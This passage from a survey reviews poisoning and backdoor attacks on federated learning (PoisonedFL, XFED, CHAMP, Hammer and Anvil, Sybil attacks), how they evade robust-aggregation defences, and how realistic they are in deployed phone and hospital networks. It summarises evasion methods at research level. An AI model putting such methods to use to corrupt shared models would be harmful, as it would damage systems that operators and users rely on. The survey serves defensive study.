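A rule that removes most of an attack's effect in each round may still fail if the remainder accumulates. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that earlier attacks lost much of this cumulative effect because their updates often switched between pushing the same weight up and down. In Fang's attack, the direction changed for only about 10% of the weights per round during the first 1,000 rounds, and the model performed badly. Later the share rose above 40%, so the updates largely cancelled out and the model recovered.

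Suppose an attacker can move a weight by one unit per round for 2,500 rounds. Pushing it in the same direction every round moves it 2,500 units. If the direction has a 40% chance of reversing each round, the weight typically ends up only about 60 units from where it started.

In the PoisonedFL attack, the malicious clients pick a random direction at the start and keep pushing the model that way. They push less hard when they infer from the published models that the server is filtering them out. They don't know which defence the server uses or anything about genuine clients' data or updates. In the main tests, 240 fake clients joined 1,200 genuine ones, so a sixth of all clients were malicious.

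Xie and colleagues tested the PoisonedFL attack against plain averaging and eight defences on five datasets. It raised the error by at least 16 percentage points in all 45 combinations, and in 29 of them the model did about as badly as guessing or worse. With the trimmed mean on MNIST, seven earlier attacks had left the error at 11% or below, but PoisonedFL raised it to 89%. FLDetector was particularly ill-suited to stopping PoisonedFL because it looks for clients who behave inconsistently over time, and PoisonedFL's malicious clients behave consistently.

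The obvious countermeasure is to look for clients who always push in exactly the same direction. Xie and colleagues tried this, then let the attackers reverse a small random part of the direction in each round. This evaded the check and weakened the attack only slightly.

However, PoisonedFL did far less damage when *XFED* (2026) tested it in a different setting. On MNIST it lowered accuracy by 4 points under FLAME and by 5 under MultiKrum, whereas Xie and colleagues had measured losses of 86 and 73 points. The clients in the later tests mostly had similar data, and all of them usually took part in every round. Some training runs were also short, with only 255 rounds on CIFAR-10, which gave the attack's small pushes less time to accumulate. These differences may explain the gap, but they also mean that neither paper shows how a defence would perform in other settings.

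### Attackers who work alone

Most of these attacks need malicious clients to coordinate, but *XFED* does not. In its scenario, malware spreads to many phones, each of which then acts on its own. An infected phone computes its honest update and pushes it in the opposite direction, by an amount it estimates from how much the shared model has been changing. It has no information about the defence or other clients.

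With 20% of clients malicious, the attack got past eight defences, but the damage varied widely. On MNIST, accuracy fell by 12 to 15 points under the median, the trimmed mean and MultiKrum. It fell by 79 points under FLAME and by 81 under FreqFed, which converts updates into frequencies before comparing them.

FLTrust, which compares updates with one computed on trusted data, lost at most 9 points in any of eight test settings. The paper discounts this success because the server in federated learning is not supposed to hold clients' data. In tests by Xie and colleagues, the PoisonedFL attack raised FLTrust's error on MNIST from 3% to 89%, which is a stronger reason for caution.

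An attacker can also use the published model as feedback. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) introduces CHAMP, an attack in which a malicious client checks each new model for traces of its backdoor. The client makes its next update look more like an honest one if it finds few traces, and attacks more strongly if it finds many. It does not need to know which rule the server uses.

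McGaughey and colleagues tested nine robust rules on two datasets, with one malicious client among ten. They report that the backdoor's success rate rose by an average of 47.07% compared with ordinary data poisoning. This figure is in percentage points, since the 18 differences in their results average about 47. The increase was much larger against some rules than others. On CIFAR-10, the success rate rose from 3% to 100% against Krum and from 1% to 82% against Bulyan. Against the geometric median it rose only from 43% to 46%, mainly because that rule already did little to stop ordinary poisoning.

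Two features of the test favour the attacker. For each rule, McGaughey and colleagues report the result for whichever of three measures of similarity to honest updates worked best for the attacker, but an attacker who did not know the rule would have to choose one in advance. The malicious client also took part in every round, so it received constant feedback, whereas most phones take part only occasionally.

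### The strongest attacker tested

*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) assumes an attacker that controls less than a majority of the clients, knows the server's rule and every setting, and sees all the honest updates in each round before choosing its own. This follows the practice in cryptography, where designers assume a nearly all-knowing opponent so that the system will also withstand weaker ones.

The paper describes adaptive backdoor attacks on 13 defences, which fall into a few types. If the server limits how much each update can influence the model, attackers use the full amount every time. If it rejects outliers, they send the most harmful update it will accept. If it tries to clean the finished model, they embed the backdoor so strongly that removing it would ruin the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

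The paper claims that four malicious clients can break all 13 defences, but it tests only seven of these attacks, on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. One malicious client was enough to break Krum, a limit on length, or cleaning alone. Two were enough to break FLAME or either of two versions of median of means, a rule that takes the median of group averages. Multi-Metrics, which scores updates by several distances at once, withstood three attackers but not four. For the other six defences, the paper predicts that the attacks would work, arguing that these defences rest on similar principles or contain a part that has already failed.

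The following table gives results on CIFAR-10. Where the results are for accuracy, the first figure is the accuracy without an attack. Where they are for backdoors, it is the success rate of an ordinary attack, if the paper gives one. The settings differ, so the results can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Year | Who broke it | Malicious share | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
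| Krum | 2017 | McGaughey and colleagues | 10% | Backdoor success from 3% to 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 2018 | Xie and colleagues | 17% | Accuracy from 65% to 10% |
| Bulyan | 2018 | McGaughey and colleagues | 10% | Backdoor success from 1% to 82% |
| Limit on length | 2019 | *Hammer and Anvil* | 5% | Backdoor success 90% |
| FLTrust | 2020 | Xie and colleagues | 17% | Accuracy from 65% to 11% |
| Centred clipping | 2021 | Yang and colleagues | 10% | Accuracy from 66% to 11% |
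| FLAME | 2022 | Yang and colleagues | 5% | Backdoor success from 13% to 75% |
| MDAM | 2022 | Yang and colleagues | 20% | Backdoor success from 5% to 81% |
| FLDetector | 2022 | Yang and colleagues | 20% | Backdoor success 84% |
| FLCert | 2022 | Xie and colleagues | 17% | Accuracy from 62% to 10% |
| Median of means | 2023 | *Hammer and Anvil* | 10% | Backdoor success nearly 100% |
| Multi-Metrics | 2023 | *Hammer and Anvil* | 20% | Backdoor success 99% |
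| FreqFed | 2023 | *XFED* | 20% | Accuracy from 81% to 51% |

### Combining two kinds of defence

*Hammer and Anvil* also proposes an explanation for these failures and a remedy. It describes each backdoor attack by one number, δ, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Outlier control, which rejects or limits unusual updates, works well when δ is large. Cleaning the model by training it a little further on data known to be clean (fine-tuning) works well when δ is small, because a faint backdoor is easy to overwrite. A defence that uses only one of these methods is vulnerable to attacks at the other end of the range of δ.

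Suppose outlier control stops every backdoor with δ above 5 and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with δ below 3. An attacker facing both can still succeed with a δ between 3 and 5. If fine-tuning could remove every backdoor with δ up to 6, the two ranges would overlap and no attack would succeed. The paper conjectures that a pair of defences with overlapping ranges exists.

The researchers combined fine-tuning with six kinds of outlier control and again attacked on CIFAR-10, with up to eight of 20 clients malicious. They counted a defence as broken when the backdoor worked more than half the time. The table's last two columns refer to the smallest number of malicious clients that broke the combination, or to eight if none did.

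| Outlier control | Attackers needed without fine-tuning | Attackers needed with it | Backdoor success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 14% | 75% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 27% | 76% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 36% | 80% |
| Limit on length | 1 | 4 | 68% | 84% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 85% | 79% |
| Median of means, repeated | 2 | 2 | 94% | 81% |

Three of the six combinations survived, and the same three also survived on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 with uneven data. This is a remarkable result against an attacker who knows so much and controls 40% of the clients. But a combination could count as surviving even though the backdoor still worked 36% of the time, which may be enough for someone who can try a trigger repeatedly, for instance on many different photographs.

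### What the surviving combinations depend on

The fine-tuning step requires clean data that resemble the clients' data. The main tests used 2,000 labelled images, 20 times FLTrust's default. That was 4% of the whole training set and slightly less than an average client held. Using more images brought little improvement. Fine-tuning pulls the model towards the server's data, so it would presumably also weaken anything the model had learned from only one unusual honest client.

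The conjecture that the two ranges overlap remains unproved, and it is interesting only if the model stays accurate. A server could remove any backdoor by discarding the shared model and training a new one on its clean data, but it would then gain nothing from its clients. In the experiments, no tested attack succeeded, and the model lost a moderate amount of accuracy. This supports the conjecture with the accuracy requirement included, but it does not rule out that an untested attack would succeed.

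How hard the researchers tried is therefore important. They reused the attacks they had built against the outlier control instead of designing new ones for the combinations, arguing that an attack that is optimal against that control is also optimal against the whole combination. This assumes that the original attacks were optimal, but the researchers found several of them by numerical search, which does not guarantee an optimum. It also assumes that δ alone determines whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning.

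The earlier example of the misclassified airline suggests that this second assumption can fail. In that example, the attacker changes a weight w₂ whose signal x₂ is zero for all ordinary planes. Fine-tuning adjusts each weight in proportion to its signal, so if the server's clean images contain only ordinary planes, w₂ never changes, however small the attacker's alteration was. Real networks seldom separate signals this neatly, but edge-case backdoors exploit the same weakness. The paper reports results for its own attack and four from earlier work, none of which targets rare natural inputs. Those four had success rates of 4% or less, except that one reached 22% against the combination with Krum.

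The test with uneven data is also narrow. It used one dataset and one degree of unevenness, 0.5 on a standard parameter whose lower values mean greater differences between clients. Backdoor success stayed between 13% and 38%. When Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean, 0.5 was their mildest setting, and Fang's attack became much more harmful as the parameter fell to 0.1. The combinations might fail at 0.1 too.

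### Weak tests of new defences

Many defences looked strong at first because their designers tested them under easy conditions. Khan and colleagues examined 50 papers that propose defences and identified six common weaknesses in the experiments. To see how much these weaknesses matter, they retested three defences, namely the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover, which tries to repair a model after an attack.

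| Common choice | Share of the 50 papers | Result of testing again |
|---|---|---|
| Using only MNIST | About 30% | Fang's attack cost the trimmed mean under 1 point on MNIST but up to 50 on CIFAR-10 |
| Giving clients similar data | About 50% | The trimmed mean and FedRecover did worse with uneven data |
| Using a slow training method | About 40% | The attack on MNIST cost 15 points with slow training and 2 with a faster method |
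| Testing only simple attacks | About 40% | A tailored attack got malicious clients past FLDetector in all but one case |
| Leaving out large phone networks | 76% | FLDetector and FedRecover need a history that occasional participants cannot supply |
| Reporting only overall accuracy | 96% | Accuracy varied greatly from client to client |

Results on easy datasets can be misleading. FLDetector identified every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without flagging any honest ones, but it missed every malicious client on FEMNIST. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the greater differences between honest clients in FEMNIST. The failure occurred even before they tried an attack designed for FLDetector, which keeps each malicious update close to what the server predicts.

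FedRecover assumes that the server has already found and removed the attackers. On MNIST, it raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, close to the original 92%. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy remained 11 and 19 points below the original. In one comparison, retraining from scratch with the honest clients reached 80% accuracy, compared with 76% for FedRecover using the same amount of communication. A server that can identify the attackers may therefore not need a special repair method.

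One of these weaknesses, slow training, may instead make a defence look worse than it is, because it gives an attacker more rounds in which to do harm. This applies to papers about attacks as well as papers about defences. Khan and colleagues also found that Fang's attack had no effect, even on plain averaging, when they simulated a very large network with only a small share of malicious clients.

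### What repeated failure can prove

Each of these experiments shows that a particular defence failed against a particular attack under particular conditions. A long series of failures is a good reason to distrust the next defence until others have attacked it, but it doesn't prove that every future defence will fail. The published failures are also a biased sample, because researchers who try to break a defence and fail have less to publish. FLTrust and MultiKrum did very badly in one study and reasonably well in another, so the verdict on a defence can depend heavily on which studies exist.

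Some attackers in these tests knew more than a real one could. The 2019, 2020 and 2021 attacks are usually tested with access to honest updates, and the attacker in *Hammer and Anvil* sees all of them. Yang and colleagues measured what this knowledge is worth. With 5% of clients malicious, their backdoor in a FLAME-protected CIFAR-10 model worked 75% of the time when the attackers knew both the defence and the honest updates. When they knew neither, it worked 50% of the time. PoisonedFL, CHAMP and *XFED* need only the published models and whatever is on the attackers' own devices, so unrealistic knowledge cannot explain the whole record. (Whether anyone could control 5% to 20% of the clients is a separate matter.)

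The failures of defences with mathematical guarantees do not contradict the proofs. FLCert needs more than twice as many groups as attackers. The tests by Xie and colleagues used 240 fake clients, which would require over 480 groups with fewer than three clients in each on average, and FLCert's certificates did not cover an attack of that size. Xie and colleagues give two reasons why robust rules such as the trimmed mean can fail despite their guarantees. The first is that the assumptions about the data and the training problem often do not hold. The second, which Trapsetter exploits, is that a small change in the weights can still cause a large change in the error rate.

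A defence's guarantee usually concerns the harm to training as a whole, not whether a backdoor succeeds. When Yang and colleagues planted a backdoor with an 81% success rate in a model protected by MDAM, the model's ordinary accuracy fell only from 73% to 72%.

Some defences have also failed where no impossibility theorem made failure unavoidable. With centred clipping, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 66% to 11% when every client had a similar mixture of images and only a tenth of clients were malicious. Differences between honest clients cannot account for a loss of that size, and a better aggregation rule could in principle have prevented most of it.

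## How large is the danger in systems that are actually deployed?

In most of the laboratory attacks that broke known defences, the attacker controlled between 5% and 20% of the clients. In a group of 20 hospitals, one malicious member is 5%. In a network of ten million phones, 5% is 500,000 devices, and an attacker would have to buy, hijack or fake every one of them. How realistic the laboratory results are therefore depends on the kind of system.

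### What a share of the clients costs

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), two of whom worked at Google, argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that researchers had greatly overstated the threat to large networks of phones. They studied attacks on overall accuracy, not backdoors. Earlier studies assumed that attackers controlled up to 25% of clients, which for Gboard, with about a billion installations, would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered at most 0.01% realistic for attackers who forge updates, because they have to break into each phone's software, and at most 0.1% for attackers who only supply false data. These limits come from earlier surveys and from discussions among experts at a Google workshop, so they are informed judgements, not measurements.

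An attacker could buy phones, at about $25 each by their estimate. The table shows how many phones each share requires and what they would cost at that price.

| Malicious share | Network of ten million phones | Network of a billion phones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 ($25,000) | 100,000 ($2.5 million) |
| 0.1% | 10,000 ($250,000) | 1 million ($25 million) |
| 5% | 500,000 ($12.5 million) | 50 million ($1.25 billion) |
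| 25% | 2.5 million ($62.5 million) | 250 million ($6.25 billion) |

The attacker also has to evade anti-malware services and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that anyone with this much access to phones could instead steal passwords or commit advertising fraud. Those alternatives may draw away criminals who want money, but are less likely to draw away a competitor who wants to make a particular service worse, a motive the same paper mentions.

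At these prices, a malicious share of 0.01% is hard to reach only in the largest networks. Many attackers could afford $25,000. But a small share limits the harm, because the error that no defence can avoid is roughly proportional to the malicious share. That error is more than 500 times smaller at 0.01% than at 5%.

### Accuracy at realistic shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested the limits they had set on FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase, a set of shopping records. Attackers who used false data mislabelled many examples. Attackers who forged updates trained the model to do worse, then scaled the resulting update to suit the defence. The table gives the accuracies that the paper's introduction reports for plain averaging.

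| Dataset | Clients (per round) | No attack | 0.1% send false data | 0.01% forge updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 (50) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 (25) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 (25) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, because in most rounds the server selects no malicious client. But losses of nine or ten percentage points would matter to most operators. The paper later gives different losses for FEMNIST, about five points from false data and two from forged updates. In the CIFAR-10 test, 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, so the researchers presumably included an attacker only in occasional rounds.

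The accuracy measure also favours plain averaging. It is the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, although a single forged update of unlimited size can ruin the model. With 50 clients per round for 500 rounds, the server makes 25,000 selections. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, about 92% of training runs will include at least one of them. The reported accuracy may then come from a round before the attack, and an operator would benefit only by recognising that the model from that round was better and keeping it.

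Random selection offers much less protection when rounds are larger. The Japanese keyboard model mentioned at the start trained for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each. If 0.01% of phones were malicious, at least one would be selected in nearly half of those rounds.

The results with simple defences are more convincing. When the server used MultiKrum, the trimmed mean or a limit on each update's length, no attack with a realistic share of malicious clients lowered accuracy by more than one point on any dataset. When 1% of clients were malicious, most losses were still below one point. In a much longer test, with 5,000 rounds and 0.1% of clients forging updates, accuracy did not fall with MultiKrum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than five points with the length limit.

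The length limit also takes far less computation. To combine 5,000 updates, MultiKrum has to compare about 12.5 million pairs, while the length limit checks each update once. Capping the number of examples a client may use also helped against false data. This is good evidence that defences requiring little computation are enough to protect large phone networks from attacks on overall accuracy, as long as the malicious share really is that small.

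### Backdoors at small shares

The evidence on backdoors is less reassuring. In 2019, Sun and colleagues tested limits on the length of clients' updates, using digits written by 3,383 people and 30 clients in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's sevens as ones. When one attacker took part in every round, a limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy, even though the attacker knew the limit. Most honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 5 failed by itself but worked once the server also added a little noise. Without any defence, the attack became less effective when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious.

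*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated these tests and extended them to text. On the digits, a limit of 5 with noise cut the backdoor's success rate from about 88% to 16%. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still worked 60% to 70% of the time with a limit of 10. The right limit evidently depends on the task, and text is closer than digits to what a phone keyboard learns.

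An earlier study, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), found that a backdoor could survive clipping and noise if 50 of the 1,000 clients in a round were malicious. Settings strict enough to stop it also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. But if 0.01% of all clients are malicious, a round of 1,000 has only about a one in ten chance of including any attacker, and would practically never include 50.

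Researchers have since tried to test backdoors under more realistic conditions. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran six backdoor attacks with 1% to 10% of clients malicious. The server picked ten of 100 clients at random in each round, and some clients had slow devices or poor connections. Many earlier tests placed a fixed number of attackers in every round. With random selection, an attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 clients to have at least four among the ten picked in 99% of rounds.

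Several attacks still worked well on photographs and text. On tabular data, most became weaker or erratic, and controlling more clients did not always help the attacker. In one case, a backdoor reached a high success rate only at a proportion of malicious clients where the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, which an operator would have noticed. An edge-case backdoor, which targets rare natural inputs, worked consistently on one of the two tabular datasets.

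Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier work exaggerated the risk but that backdoors remain a real threat. They used plain averaging throughout, so their results show the risk to an undefended system. The smallest share of malicious clients they tested, 1%, is 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for forged updates, so the results apply more to small networks than to Gboard.

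### Attackers who need to succeed only once

An attacker may need only the released version of a model to be faulty. Cao and Gong (2022) object in *MPAF* that security concerns the worst case, and that one malicious client can do serious damage if the server selects it near the end of training. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, the chance that the server selects at least one of them in the last ten rounds is about 5% with 50 clients per round and above 99% with 6,500.

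Whether such an attack succeeds depends on what the operator checks. A limit on the length of each update would reduce the influence of one client among 6,500 to almost nothing. Without one, the last update could ruin the model. Ordinary testing would probably reveal that damage, and the operator could return to an earlier version, but the same testing can miss a backdoor.

Backdoors often fade when the attacker stops taking part, according to a guide to machine learning attacks by the US standards agency NIST (2025). They last longer if the attacker hides them in weights that the model seldom uses. Edge-case backdoors also tend to last, but in the 2020 tests the attacker needed to control 0.5% to 1% of all clients, or 50,000 to 100,000 phones in a network of ten million. In a small open network, an attacker could reach that share with a handful of clients.

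### Inventing clients instead of capturing them

The prices in the table are based on every client being a real phone. A Sybil attack, which John Douceur described in 2002, needs only false identities. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) points out that if all clients have equal influence, an attacker with enough false identities can overpower any number of honest clients.

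Cao and Gong used this idea to answer Shejwalkar and colleagues. Free programs can imitate Android phones, and one computer can run several of these imitations. The fake clients have no genuine data, so the attack uses only the models the server sends out. As in the attack Sun and colleagues describe, each fake client sends an enlarged update that points from the current model to a target model. Here the target is a useless model, such as one with random weights, and all the fake clients push the global model towards it in every round. On shopping records, adding one fake client for every ten genuine ones reduced accuracy under the trimmed mean by 32%, even though the server knew how many fakes were in each round.

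In a network of ten million phones, 10% would still mean a million fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that operators already keep such attackers out, and argue that a company that cannot should fix its identity checks before using federated learning.

In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) consider large numbers of fake clients impossible in Gboard and Apple's Siri, which they say are properly protected, but possible in applications built on other companies' software. They also describe a mixed attack, in which the attacker compromises a few real clients, trains a generative model on their data, and uses its output to make many fake clients more effective.

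*XFED* considers infecting genuine devices a more realistic way to reach a large share of clients than creating fake ones, and cites real cases of malware spreading silently. Infecting devices would avoid the cost of buying phones. The cases show that malware can spread widely, but not that anyone has used it against federated learning.

### How operators check who joins

Google wants phones to take part anonymously, so it cannot verify users' identities. Its system instead uses Android's remote attestation to check the device and the app. According to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019), this gives some protection against poisoning through compromised devices. The paper leaves open the problem of content farms that use large numbers of genuine, unmodified phones to steer a model. That problem remains open in the newer Gboard system, where phones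 can still upload false data.

According to *Vronicle* (2021), reports from SafetyNet, Google's attestation service at the time, helped to show whether someone had taken full control of a phone's operating system, replaced it, or unlocked the program that starts it. They also helped to show whether the hardware and the app were genuine, which made it harder to use imitation phones.

Other developers can use similar checks. *Project Florida* (2023), a system for adding federated learning to apps, requires an attestation certificate before a device can join and supports Google's and Huawei's attestation services.

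A strict attestation check shuts out people who have installed their own operating system, along with their data, even though they may be honest. Attackers also adapt. According to *Vronicle*, a tool called Magisk could fool earlier versions of SafetyNet because the checks ran inside the operating system. Google later added checks based on a protected part of the processor.

An attacker with genuine phones may also be able to take part unusually often. In the system Bonawitz and colleagues describe, phones train only while they are idle, charging and on an unmetered connection such as Wi-Fi. The server chooses at random from the phones connected at the time. If honest phones are available a tenth of the time and the attacker's phones are always available, an attacker with 0.01% of all phones could have about 0.1% of the available ones. The server tells phones when to reconnect, which may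 reduce this advantage.

Stricter entry checks are better suited to hospitals and banks, which usually know whom they are working with. They are a serious drawback for training that should run unnoticed in the background. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023), which considers training without a central server, notes that existing controls often make joining harder or require an invitation.

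### One bad member among a few

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider forged updates an unrealistic threat among banks or hospitals, because contracts bind the members, professionals maintain their software, and an outsider would have to stay inside a member's systems throughout training. They therefore tested only false data from the members' own customers or patients, in a system with 50 institutions. The false data had no effect even with plain averaging, whether it was spread evenly or concentrated in a few institutions.

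The argument about contracts is plausible, but no experiment has tested it. A contract also does less to deter a member who thinks nobody will notice. In a group of four, one attacker makes up 25% of the members, and Malkani's tests with four heart hospitals showed that such an attacker can considerably harm another hospital without sending unusual updates.

Identity checks can at least stop one member from posing as several. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) proposes such checks for hospitals and tests what happens without them. Robust rules worked while fake hospitals were a minority, but all three rules in one comparison failed when fakes made up 50% or 60% of the participants.

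The same study tested FoolsGold, the defence proposed in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, which gives less weight to clients that send similar updates. The attacker defeated it by adding different noise to each fake client's update. The honest hospitals' updates were then more alike than the fake ones, so FoolsGold gave the honest hospitals less weight. Krum withstood this attack because the noisy updates lay far from one another. Fake clients run by one attacker do not always send similar updates, which is a good reason to check identities before training starts.

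### What operators use and what officials advise

Operators seem to use few of the defences researchers have proposed. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues reported that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule used in deployed applications, citing systems from Google, Apple and others. In 2026, Chen and colleagues listed 14 federated learning platforms and found robust aggregation rules such as Krum or Bulyan in only three, from IBM, Alibaba and the Flower project. Several of these platforms are only simulators, and a company may add private safeguards that such a list would miss. Chen and colleagues attribute the slow adoption to the defences' complexity and the extra computing and infrastructure they need.

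NIST says in its guide that determined attackers can get around robust aggregation by designing their updates with the defence in mind. Clipping and differential privacy help to some extent, but they usually lower accuracy and "do not provide complete mitigation". NIST also notes that attacks on overall accuracy usually require control of a large percentage of clients, which supports part of Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument.

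The Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor jointly published *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* in 2025, which describes the technology and does not set policy. It says that phones remain difficult to protect because their owners generally lack an organisation's expertise and resources. It also says that looking for statistical outliers can usually mitigate data poisoning. That is too optimistic for attackers who adapt, since they have beaten many outlier filters in the laboratory.

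### Known attacks

NIST describes three documented cases of poisoning outside the laboratory, and none of them involved federated learning.

- In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day.
- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, so that later malicious messages would get through.
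- Someone submitted many slightly different samples of one family of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, and caused it to misclassify them.

These attackers supplied bad examples to systems that, like many federated systems, kept learning from new input. They didn't need access to the training software. The cases suggest that people will poison a model when it is easy and they have something to gain. NIST adds that poisoning is hard to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training.

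This list is not meant to be complete, and the lack of a federated case on it is weak evidence of safety. Tay's failure was public and obvious, whereas a backdoor has no effect until someone uses the input that triggers it. Even a loss of accuracy can go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a model that could have reached 85% accuracy but reaches only 78% to 82% under attack. Its operator has no unpoisoned version for comparison and may assume that the model can't do better. If the system also uses secure aggregation, the operator can't inspect the individual updates.
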